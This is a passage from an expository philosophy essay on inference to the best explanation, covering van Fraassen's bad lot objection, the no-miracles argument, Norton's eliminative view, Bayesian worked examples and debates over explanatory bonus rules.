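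Lipton replied that van Fraassen's position is unstable. Van Fraassen seems to grant that scientists can reliably rank the hypotheses they have, and to deny only that the true one is likely to be among them. But scientists rely on background theories to rank hypotheses, and their rankings will be reliable only if those theories are largely true. Scientists reached those theories by earlier inferences of the same kind, so the truth must often have been among the hypotheses they considered. Van Fraassen could answer that scientists don't rank reliably either, but Lipton thought this would leave him doubting nearly all inference from experience.

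Dellsén replies that ranking can be reliable relative to scientists' background beliefs, even if those beliefs are false, just as a good logician can reason correctly from false premises. Geologists in the early twentieth century, for example, were right to rank fixed continents above Alfred Wegener's theory of drifting ones, given what they believed about the Earth's interior. This reply seems to succeed, and Vulcan adds a further difficulty for Lipton. Le Verrier's background theory was very nearly true and had worked well for Neptune, but the small error in it was what he needed to find.

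Van Fraassen's objection shows that an explanation must do more than beat its available rivals, because people also need some reason to think that the truth is among the explanations they are considering. This doesn't mean that they should stop inferring explanations. Cabrera points out that any method of going beyond the evidence will mislead people whose background beliefs are bad enough. Psillos argued that van Fraassen's objections, if they worked, would reduce van Fraassen's own view of science to scepticism. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) deny this in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*.

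### Can anyone show that the rule is reliable?

The philosopher Richard Boyd tried to show in the 1980s that such inferences are generally trustworthy. Scientists use accepted theories to design experiments, assess data and choose between new hypotheses, and these methods keep producing theories that predict more accurately. Boyd argued that the best explanation of this success is that the accepted theories are at least approximately true. Since scientists mostly arrived at those theories by inference to the best explanation, he concluded that this kind of inference must be reliable. Musgrave's *The 'Miracle Argument' For Scientific Realism* sums up the family of arguments to which Boyd's belongs as the claim that the success of science would be miraculous if its theories were not at least approximately true.

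Larry Laudan and Arthur Fine objected that Boyd's argument was circular because it used inference to the best explanation to defend inference to the best explanation. Psillos replied that an argument is always faulty if it is premise-circular, meaning that its conclusion is among its premises, but that Boyd's was only rule-circular, meaning that it used the rule whose reliability it was defending. Psillos held that rule-circularity is acceptable as long as using the rule does not guarantee a favourable verdict. In Boyd's case it didn't, since the best explanation of scientific success might have been something else.

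Douven tests this reply with a parody in which scientists always infer the worst explanation. Their theories fail constantly. The worst explanation of this failure is that their rule is reliable, so they follow the rule and conclude that it is. This absurd argument is rule-circular in the same way as Boyd's.

Psillos can answer this because he also required that there be no reason to distrust the rule, and those scientists have plenty of reasons to distrust theirs. But Douven asks how many false conclusions it would take to give us a reason to distrust inference to the best explanation. Psillos also aimed only to reassure people who already trust the rule. Boyd's argument gives them a real check on it, since the argument could have turned out badly, but it gives van Fraassen no reason to change his mind, because he doesn't trust the rule to begin with.

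Some defenders say people can be justified in using a reliable rule even if they cannot prove it is reliable. Newman (2009), in *The No-Miracles Argument, reliabilism, and a methodological version of the generality problem*, objects that it is hard to say which rule to assess. Le Verrier's inference about Mercury was an inference to the best explanation, but it was also an inference from an irregular orbit to an unseen planet, and from a theory that had always worked before. These rules could have very different success rates.

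A more direct approach is to count successes. Each time an inference like the one about Neptune turns out to be correct, it supports the claim that the rule is reliable, just as each black raven supports the claim that all ravens are black. This avoids the circle. But a fair count has to include failures such as Vulcan, and it can be hard to say what counts as a success. Douven cites as a success J. J. Thomson's inference in 1897 that cathode rays are streams of charged particles, now commonly regarded as the discovery of the electron. Norton counts the same inference as a mistake, because Thomson had concluded that the rays were not waves, and experiments in 1927 showed that electrons also behave as waves.

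### Support from the failure of rivals

Norton looked for a feature of good explanations that makes them evidence of truth, but could not find one in standard scientific examples. In case after case, the support came from the weaknesses of rival explanations.

| Favoured hypothesis | Main rival | What counted against the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Burning substances combine with oxygen | They give off phlogiston | Phlogiston would have to be lighter than nothing |
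| Species arose by natural selection | A creator made each species separately | Useless traits, such as webbed feet on geese that rarely swim |
| Cathode rays are charged particles | They are waves in the ether | A uniform magnetic field would not bend such waves |
| General relativity explains Mercury's orbit | Unseen matter, or a change to Newton's law | Conflict with observation, or assumptions with no independent support |
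| The Big Bang left the background radiation | The universe has always looked much the same | Failure to account for the radiation that astronomers measured |

Norton finds that rival explanations lose in two ways. Either the evidence contradicts them, or they need extra assumptions for which nobody has evidence, which he calls an "evidential debt". Le Verrier made such an assumption when he proposed an unseen planet near the Sun to explain Mercury's orbit. Norton argues that if astronomers had found the planet, Newton's theory would have explained the orbit completely, and general relativity, which adds another 43 arcseconds a century, would have given the wrong answer despite its beauty.

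This is a strong argument against treating loveliness as evidence in its own right, but it undermines less of Harman's rule than Norton suggests. Much of what Harman meant by "ad hoc" is that a hypothesis needs an unsupported extra assumption. Looking for such assumptions also cannot settle every case, because successful theories sometimes need them too. Darwin needed the Earth to be far older than some physicists of his day allowed, and he could not show the intermediate stages of the eye. His readers still had to judge whether these weaknesses were worse than the problems with separate creation.

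Defeating the known rivals shows only that a hypothesis is better than they are, and Norton agrees with van Fraassen that the further step to its truth is the weak one. That step is safest when background facts show that the list of candidate hypotheses is complete. Suppose a mechanic knows that only the battery, the wiring or the starter motor could be stopping a car from starting, and finds that the battery and the wiring are sound. She can validly conclude that the starter motor is at fault. She is not affirming the consequent, because her conclusion follows from the complete list and the elimination of the other two candidates. Le Verrier could not argue this way about Mercury because he had no complete list of candidates.

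## How probable does an observed effect make a hypothesis?

People who lack the mechanic's complete list of causes can still ask how much an observed effect should raise their confidence in a hypothesis. The standard tool for answering this is Bayes' theorem, a result in probability theory.

### What the theorem adds to "if H then E"

The theorem uses three numbers. The prior probability, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before anyone takes the evidence into account. The likelihood, P(E|H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the probability of the evidence whether or not the hypothesis is true. Together they give the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in:

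P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) ÷ P(E)

P(H) × P(E|H) is the probability that H and E are both true. Dividing it by P(E) gives the share of cases with E in which H is also true.

Suppose H guarantees E, as in the first premise of affirming the consequent. Then P(E|H) is 1, and the formula becomes P(H|E) = P(H) ÷ P(E). Dividing P(H) by a number below 1 gives a larger number, so E raises the probability of H whenever P(H) is above 0 and P(E) is below 1. Affirming the consequent therefore nearly always gives its conclusion some support, even though it fails as a proof.

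The mathematician George Pólya made this a rule of plausible reasoning in 1954: if A implies B, and B turns out to be true, then A becomes more credible. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau object to the rule in Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya’s Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* In their example, trains from Hilversum to Amsterdam run every 15 minutes on Mondays. If they run that often every day, then their doing so today is no reason to think it is Monday. This is the case where P(E) is 1, so Pólya's rule holds only if B was not already certain. Wagenmakers and Gronau wonder whether the problem ever arises in mathematics, and it does. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, implies that 14 is such a sum. But 7 is prime, so 14 would be 7 + 7 even if the conjecture were false.

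An observed effect can make a hypothesis more probable and still leave it improbable. If a card drawn from a full pack is the ace of spades, it is black. Learning that the card is black doubles the probability that it is the ace of spades, but only from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. The increase also does not help to choose between rival hypotheses that all guarantee the evidence. When Fred saw his back door open, burglary and his own forgetfulness became more probable by the same factor, so whichever was more probable before remained more probable.

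H is more probable than not when P(H|E) is greater than P(not-H|E). Both of these have P(E) as their divisor, so it cancels out and leaves the condition:

P(H) × P(E|H) > P(not-H) × P(E|not-H)

Someone who knows only that H guarantees E knows one of these numbers, P(E|H). They still need the prior and P(E|not-H), the probability of E if H is false.

### The wet street in numbers

An invented example shows how much these two numbers matter. Suppose rain always wets the street, and something else wets it on 10% of dry nights. In a town where it rains on 40% of nights, 1,000 nights include 400 with rain and 600 without. The street is wet after all 400 rainy nights and 60 of the dry ones, so when the street is wet, it has rained in 400 of 460 cases, or 87%. In a desert town where it rains on 1% of nights, the street is wet after 10 rainy nights and 99 dry ones, so when the street is wet, it has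 rained only 9% of the time.

| | Rainy town | Desert town |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 40% | 1% |
| Street is wet | 87% | 9% |
| Street and courtyard are both wet | 99% | 50% |

The last row adds a courtyard, which is always wet after rain and is also wet after 10% of dry nights. If the causes that wet the courtyard on dry nights are independent of those that wet the street, both will be wet after only 1% of dry nights. Davies was therefore right to give weight to the second window, because without rain the street cleaners and the neighbour's car would have had to coincide. If a single burst pipe wet both the street and the courtyard whenever either was wet after a dry night, the courtyard would add no evidence, and the figures would stay at 87% and 9%.

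The 10% has to cover every cause other than rain, including those nobody has thought of. Van Fraassen's bad lot objection is therefore also a reason to doubt this number. To calculate the probability of Vulcan in 1859, Le Verrier would have needed to know how probable Mercury's drift was without the planet, but general relativity, the theory that made it probable, did not yet exist.

### The fallacy as a shortcut

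Floridi argues that affirming the consequent is Bayes' theorem with some of its probabilities left out. In his example, 2% of Jill's emails carry a virus, and her antivirus software blocks 95% of these and 5% of the clean ones. Out of 10,000 emails, it blocks 190 of the 200 infected ones and 490 of the 9,800 clean ones, so only 28% of the blocked mail is infected. Jill's friend Maggie reasons that the software blocks infected mail, so everything it has blocked must be infected. She would be right if the software never blocked clean mail, because P(E|not-H), the probability that a clean email is blocked, would then be zero and the inference would be certain.

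Floridi concludes that the fallacy is a quick way of getting information, and that it comes closer to validity the less the missing probabilities matter. Maggie's shortcut would work fairly well if the software wrongly blocked only one clean email in a thousand, since about 95% of the blocked mail would then be infected. It would work equally well with the original software if half of all her mail carried viruses. But she can't tell from the shortcut whether she is in either situation. Floridi defends her for playing safe. If viruses are harmful enough, that may be a sensible reason to leave the mail unopened, but it isn't a reason to believe the mail is infected.

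In *Affirming the explanandum*, Trpin (2024) treats inferring an explanation from the fact to be explained (the explanandum) as a probabilistic relative of affirming the consequent. Trpin considers the inference justified when learning the fact sufficiently raises the probability of the explanation. The justification is strongest when people learn the fact with certainty or high probability and the hypothesis explains it strongly.

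The wet street example shows why "sufficiently" has to refer to the final probability. In the desert town, a wet street makes rain nine times as probable but still unlikely, while in the rainy town it only about doubles the probability but makes rain likely. The probability of rain also depends on how certain the evidence is. Suppose someone in the rainy town glimpses the street through a dirty window and is only 70% sure that it is wet. A dry street would rule out rain, so the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence gives rain a probability of 70% of 87%, or about 61%.

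### A bonus for the best explanation

None of these calculations depends on whether H explains E, so they apply just as well to the falling barometer and the storm. Defenders of inference to the best explanation who think explanation should affect one's confidence in H have to say where it enters the calculation. Bayes' rule, as distinct from Bayes' theorem, is the advice to adopt P(H|E) as one's new confidence in H on learning E. Van Fraassen argued in 1989 that these defenders' own rule is redundant if they follow Bayes' rule, and that if they depart from it, they will accept bets that are certain to lose them money.

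*On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation* (Pettigrew, 2021) illustrates the second half of the dilemma with an urn of three balls. Either two are violet and one is green, or two are green and one is violet, and both cases are equally probable. Someone draws a violet ball. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the urn is mostly violet is now two thirds. An explanationist might add a bonus to the hypothesis that best explains the draw. In the version that Igor Douven has studied most, the explanationist adds a fixed amount to P(H) × P(E|H) for that hypothesis, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. With a bonus of one sixth, the probability that the urn is mostly violet becomes three quarters.

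A bookmaker can exploit this. Before the draw, the explanationist thinks £8 is a fair price for a ticket that pays £12 if the urn is mostly violet, with the sale void unless the ball drawn is violet. He thinks the same of a matching ticket for green. The bookmaker buys both from him. If the ball is violet, the green sale is void, and the explanationist now thinks the violet ticket is worth £9. He buys it back at that price and loses £1, whatever is in the urn. If the ball is green, he loses £1 on the green ticket in the same way.

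Douven points out that a person could avoid the loss by starting from different priors, chosen so that Bayes' rule itself produces the 75%. But if both colours are still equally probable on the draw, the person would have to believe that an urn with two violet balls out of three yields a violet ball 75% of the time.

His better reply is that a risk of losing money may be worth taking if the rule has other advantages. In simulations with a coin of unknown bias, he found that the bonus rule on average gave the true bias a high probability much sooner than Bayes' rule did. In *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism*, Douven and Schupbach (2015) suggest that using the bonus rule could let a scientist publish sooner or a stock trader buy sooner. They accept that Bayes' rule minimises expected inaccuracy, but think that getting near the truth quickly is an equally legitimate goal.

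The gain in speed is real, but it comes with overconfidence. In the urn example, the first ball drawn matches the majority two thirds of the time, so someone who is 75% confident after every first draw is too confident. A trader who wants to act sooner can decide to act at 67%, without pretending that it is 75%. Pettigrew concludes that Bayes' rule is the only rational way to respond to evidence. Whether or not that is true in general, faster results in simulations are not by themselves a reason to abandon the rule.

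Nevin Climenhaga (2017), in *Inference to the Best Explanation Made Incoherent*, raises a more serious problem, which involves no bets. Each of four urns holds four balls. The balls in the first urn are all white, two in the second are black, three in the third are black, and all those in the fourth are black. A coin toss narrows the choice to the first and fourth urns if it lands heads, or the second and third if it lands tails, and another toss decides between the remaining two. Someone then draws a black ball from the chosen urn.

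Tails explains the black ball better than heads does, because it gives a black ball a probability of 5/8 instead of 1/2. Among the urns, the fourth explains it best. But the fourth urn is possible only if the coin landed heads, so a person who infers the best explanation of each kind ends up with contradictory beliefs. Giving better explanations a bonus in probability causes similar problems.

| After drawing a black ball | Bayes' rule | With a bonus of 1/8 |
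|---|---|---|
| The coin landed heads | 44% | 36% |
| The urn is the fourth | 44% | 55% |

A black ball rules out the first urn, so these two claims must now be either both true or both false. But any bonus above zero gives them different probabilities.

An explanationist could give the bonus only to complete combinations, such as "heads and the fourth urn". Climenhaga answers that real people can't list every complete combination of facts that bears on their evidence, and don't usually want such explanations. Doctors and juries ask separate questions at several levels, such as who killed the victim, why, and whether the killer planned it. He describes a trial in which the best answer to each of these questions has a probability of two thirds, but the three answers can't all be true. The trial is less damaging to inference to the best explanation than the urn example is to bonuses, because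 anyone who believes whatever is at least 60% probable would face the same problem, even if they didn't care about explanation.

### What people do, and what works in a model

People may add something like a bonus anyway. Schupbach showed each of 26 participants two urns. The first held 30 black balls and 10 white, the second 15 black and 25 white. He chose an urn by tossing a coin, kept the result hidden, and drew ten balls one at a time without replacement. After each draw, participants rated how well each urn would explain the balls so far, from "extremely poor" to "extremely good", and estimated the probability that he had chosen the first urn.

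Douven and Schupbach later tested what best predicted these estimates. The correct Bayesian probabilities alone accounted for 83% of the variation. Adding the participants' ratings of the two explanations raised this to 90%. Douven also reports that participants who gave more weight to explanation tended to be more accurate.

The improvement is clear, but it is less clear how to interpret it. People gave their ratings and estimates at the same time, so both may reflect a single hunch about which urn it was. Douven and Schupbach also tried replacing the ratings with scores calculated from the probabilities, using various formulas for explanatory power. These scores avoid the problem of a shared hunch, but the best of them accounted for only 86%. Since they contain no information beyond the probabilities, they may only reflect a systematic error in how people judge probabilities. The experiment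 was also small and used one artificial task.

De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes (2025), in *Assessing inference to the best explanation posteriors*, studied the question with a computer model of a financial market instead of urns. Simulated traders set the price of an asset, and the researchers tried to recover the model's hidden settings from the average and spread of the prices. Several methods that gave weight to explanatory quality did better than the Bayesian method most of the time, though the results varied with the circumstances and the measure of success.

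They had no good way to choose priors, so they treated all the settings as equally probable. But Bayes' rule is guaranteed to give the best results on average only if the priors match how often each setting occurs and accuracy is measured in a suitable way. The result is therefore a reason to try explanatory methods when priors are arbitrary, but a weaker reason to prefer them when people have good priors.

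### Explanation as a source of the numbers

Lipton's answer to this difficulty was that people should follow Bayes' rule but use explanatory considerations to estimate the priors and likelihoods. Pettigrew recalls an evening in his boyhood when he and a friend, sitting in the friend's kitchen, saw a shadow pass on its way to the bathroom and return. They then saw a second shadow come back from the bathroom, which they had thought was empty. Pettigrew concluded that they had missed the friend's mother going in, while the friend concluded that it was a ghost and still thinks so. They may have disagreed about how probable ghosts were to begin with, or about how likely a ghost would be to appear in this way. Neither had any statistics, so asking how each explanation would work was a natural way to estimate these probabilities.

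Critics reply that this is too vague. Douven imagines a neighbour who, for no reason, already gives the best explanation a higher prior than an explanationist would, and asks what Lipton would have him change. In *Confirmation by Explanation*, Tešić, Eva and Hartmann (2017) add that explanation becomes a mere aid to Bayesian reasoning. That is true, but people need an aid when they have no figures. The more serious worry is that explanation may be a poor aid, given the experiments in which people overrated simple explanations.

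Tešić and colleagues try to give explanation a larger role without breaking Bayes' rule. They treat "H is the best available explanation of E" as a further fact that a person can learn. This fact has no bearing on the probability of H until E is observed, since explaining something that never happened, however well, is no sign that H is true. Once E is known, the fact raises the probability of H further, provided that E favours H over its rivals more strongly when H is the best explanation than when it isn't. The mathematics is sound, but the proviso assumes the link between explanation and truth that a sceptic would dispute.

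William Roche and Elliott Sober denied in 2013 that there is any such extra support. *Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* illustrates their argument with a heavy smoker called Smith. If the records show that 60% of heavy smokers get lung cancer, the probability that Smith has it is 60%. The fact that smoking causes cancer explains the records, but learning it doesn't change that probability. Roche and Sober concluded that explanatoriness is irrelevant as evidence.

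Kevin McCain and Ted Poston replied that an explanation can make a probability more resilient, meaning that new evidence moves it less. Suppose the 60% came from the records of 1,000 heavy smokers, and a misleading batch of 100 more arrives, none of whom has cancer. Someone with only the records would lower the estimate to about 55%. Someone who also knows that smoking causes cancer should stay closer to 60%.

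If McCain and Poston are right, the causal claim does affect probabilities, though not the one that Roche and Sober calculated. But the bare claim that smoking causes cancer doesn't specify how often it does, so it gives little reason to keep the probability at 60% in particular. Knowing how the chemicals in smoke damage lung cells might give such a reason. Also, the frequencies in Roche and Sober's example are already known, so explanation can add very little. The example doesn't show that explanation is useless to somebody who has to estimate the frequencies.

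*Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* proposes that explanation can help to justify a belief without making it more probable. It starts with an example from the philosopher Lara Buchak. Somebody has stolen your phone, and the only suspects are Jake and Barbara. If all you know is that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, the probability that Jake did it is about 91%, yet it seems wrong to believe that he did. Suppose instead that men and women steal phones equally often, but you discover that the phone held pictures proving that Jake had committed a crime. This also brings the probability to 91%, but now the belief seems justified.

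On this proposal, the motive lets you understand why the phone is missing, and that understanding makes a high probability more stable. The proposal draws on Hannes Leitgeb's view that a justified belief needs a probability that would stay high given anything the believer regards as possible. This would explain why a detailed explanation can be worth having even though added detail never makes a hypothesis more probable. For example, "Smoke contains chemicals that damage lung cells and so cause cancer" cannot be more probable than "smoking causes cancer", because the first claim implies the second.

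The phone example does suggest that a high probability is not always enough for belief, but it is less clear that understanding is what is missing. Buchak also considers an eyewitness, right 90% of the time, who says that Jake took the phone. Believing the witness seems reasonable, though the witness says nothing about why Jake would want the phone. An explanationist can answer that Jake's guilt would explain the testimony. More simply, though, the motive and the testimony are both evidence about Jake in particular, and the statistic about men is not.
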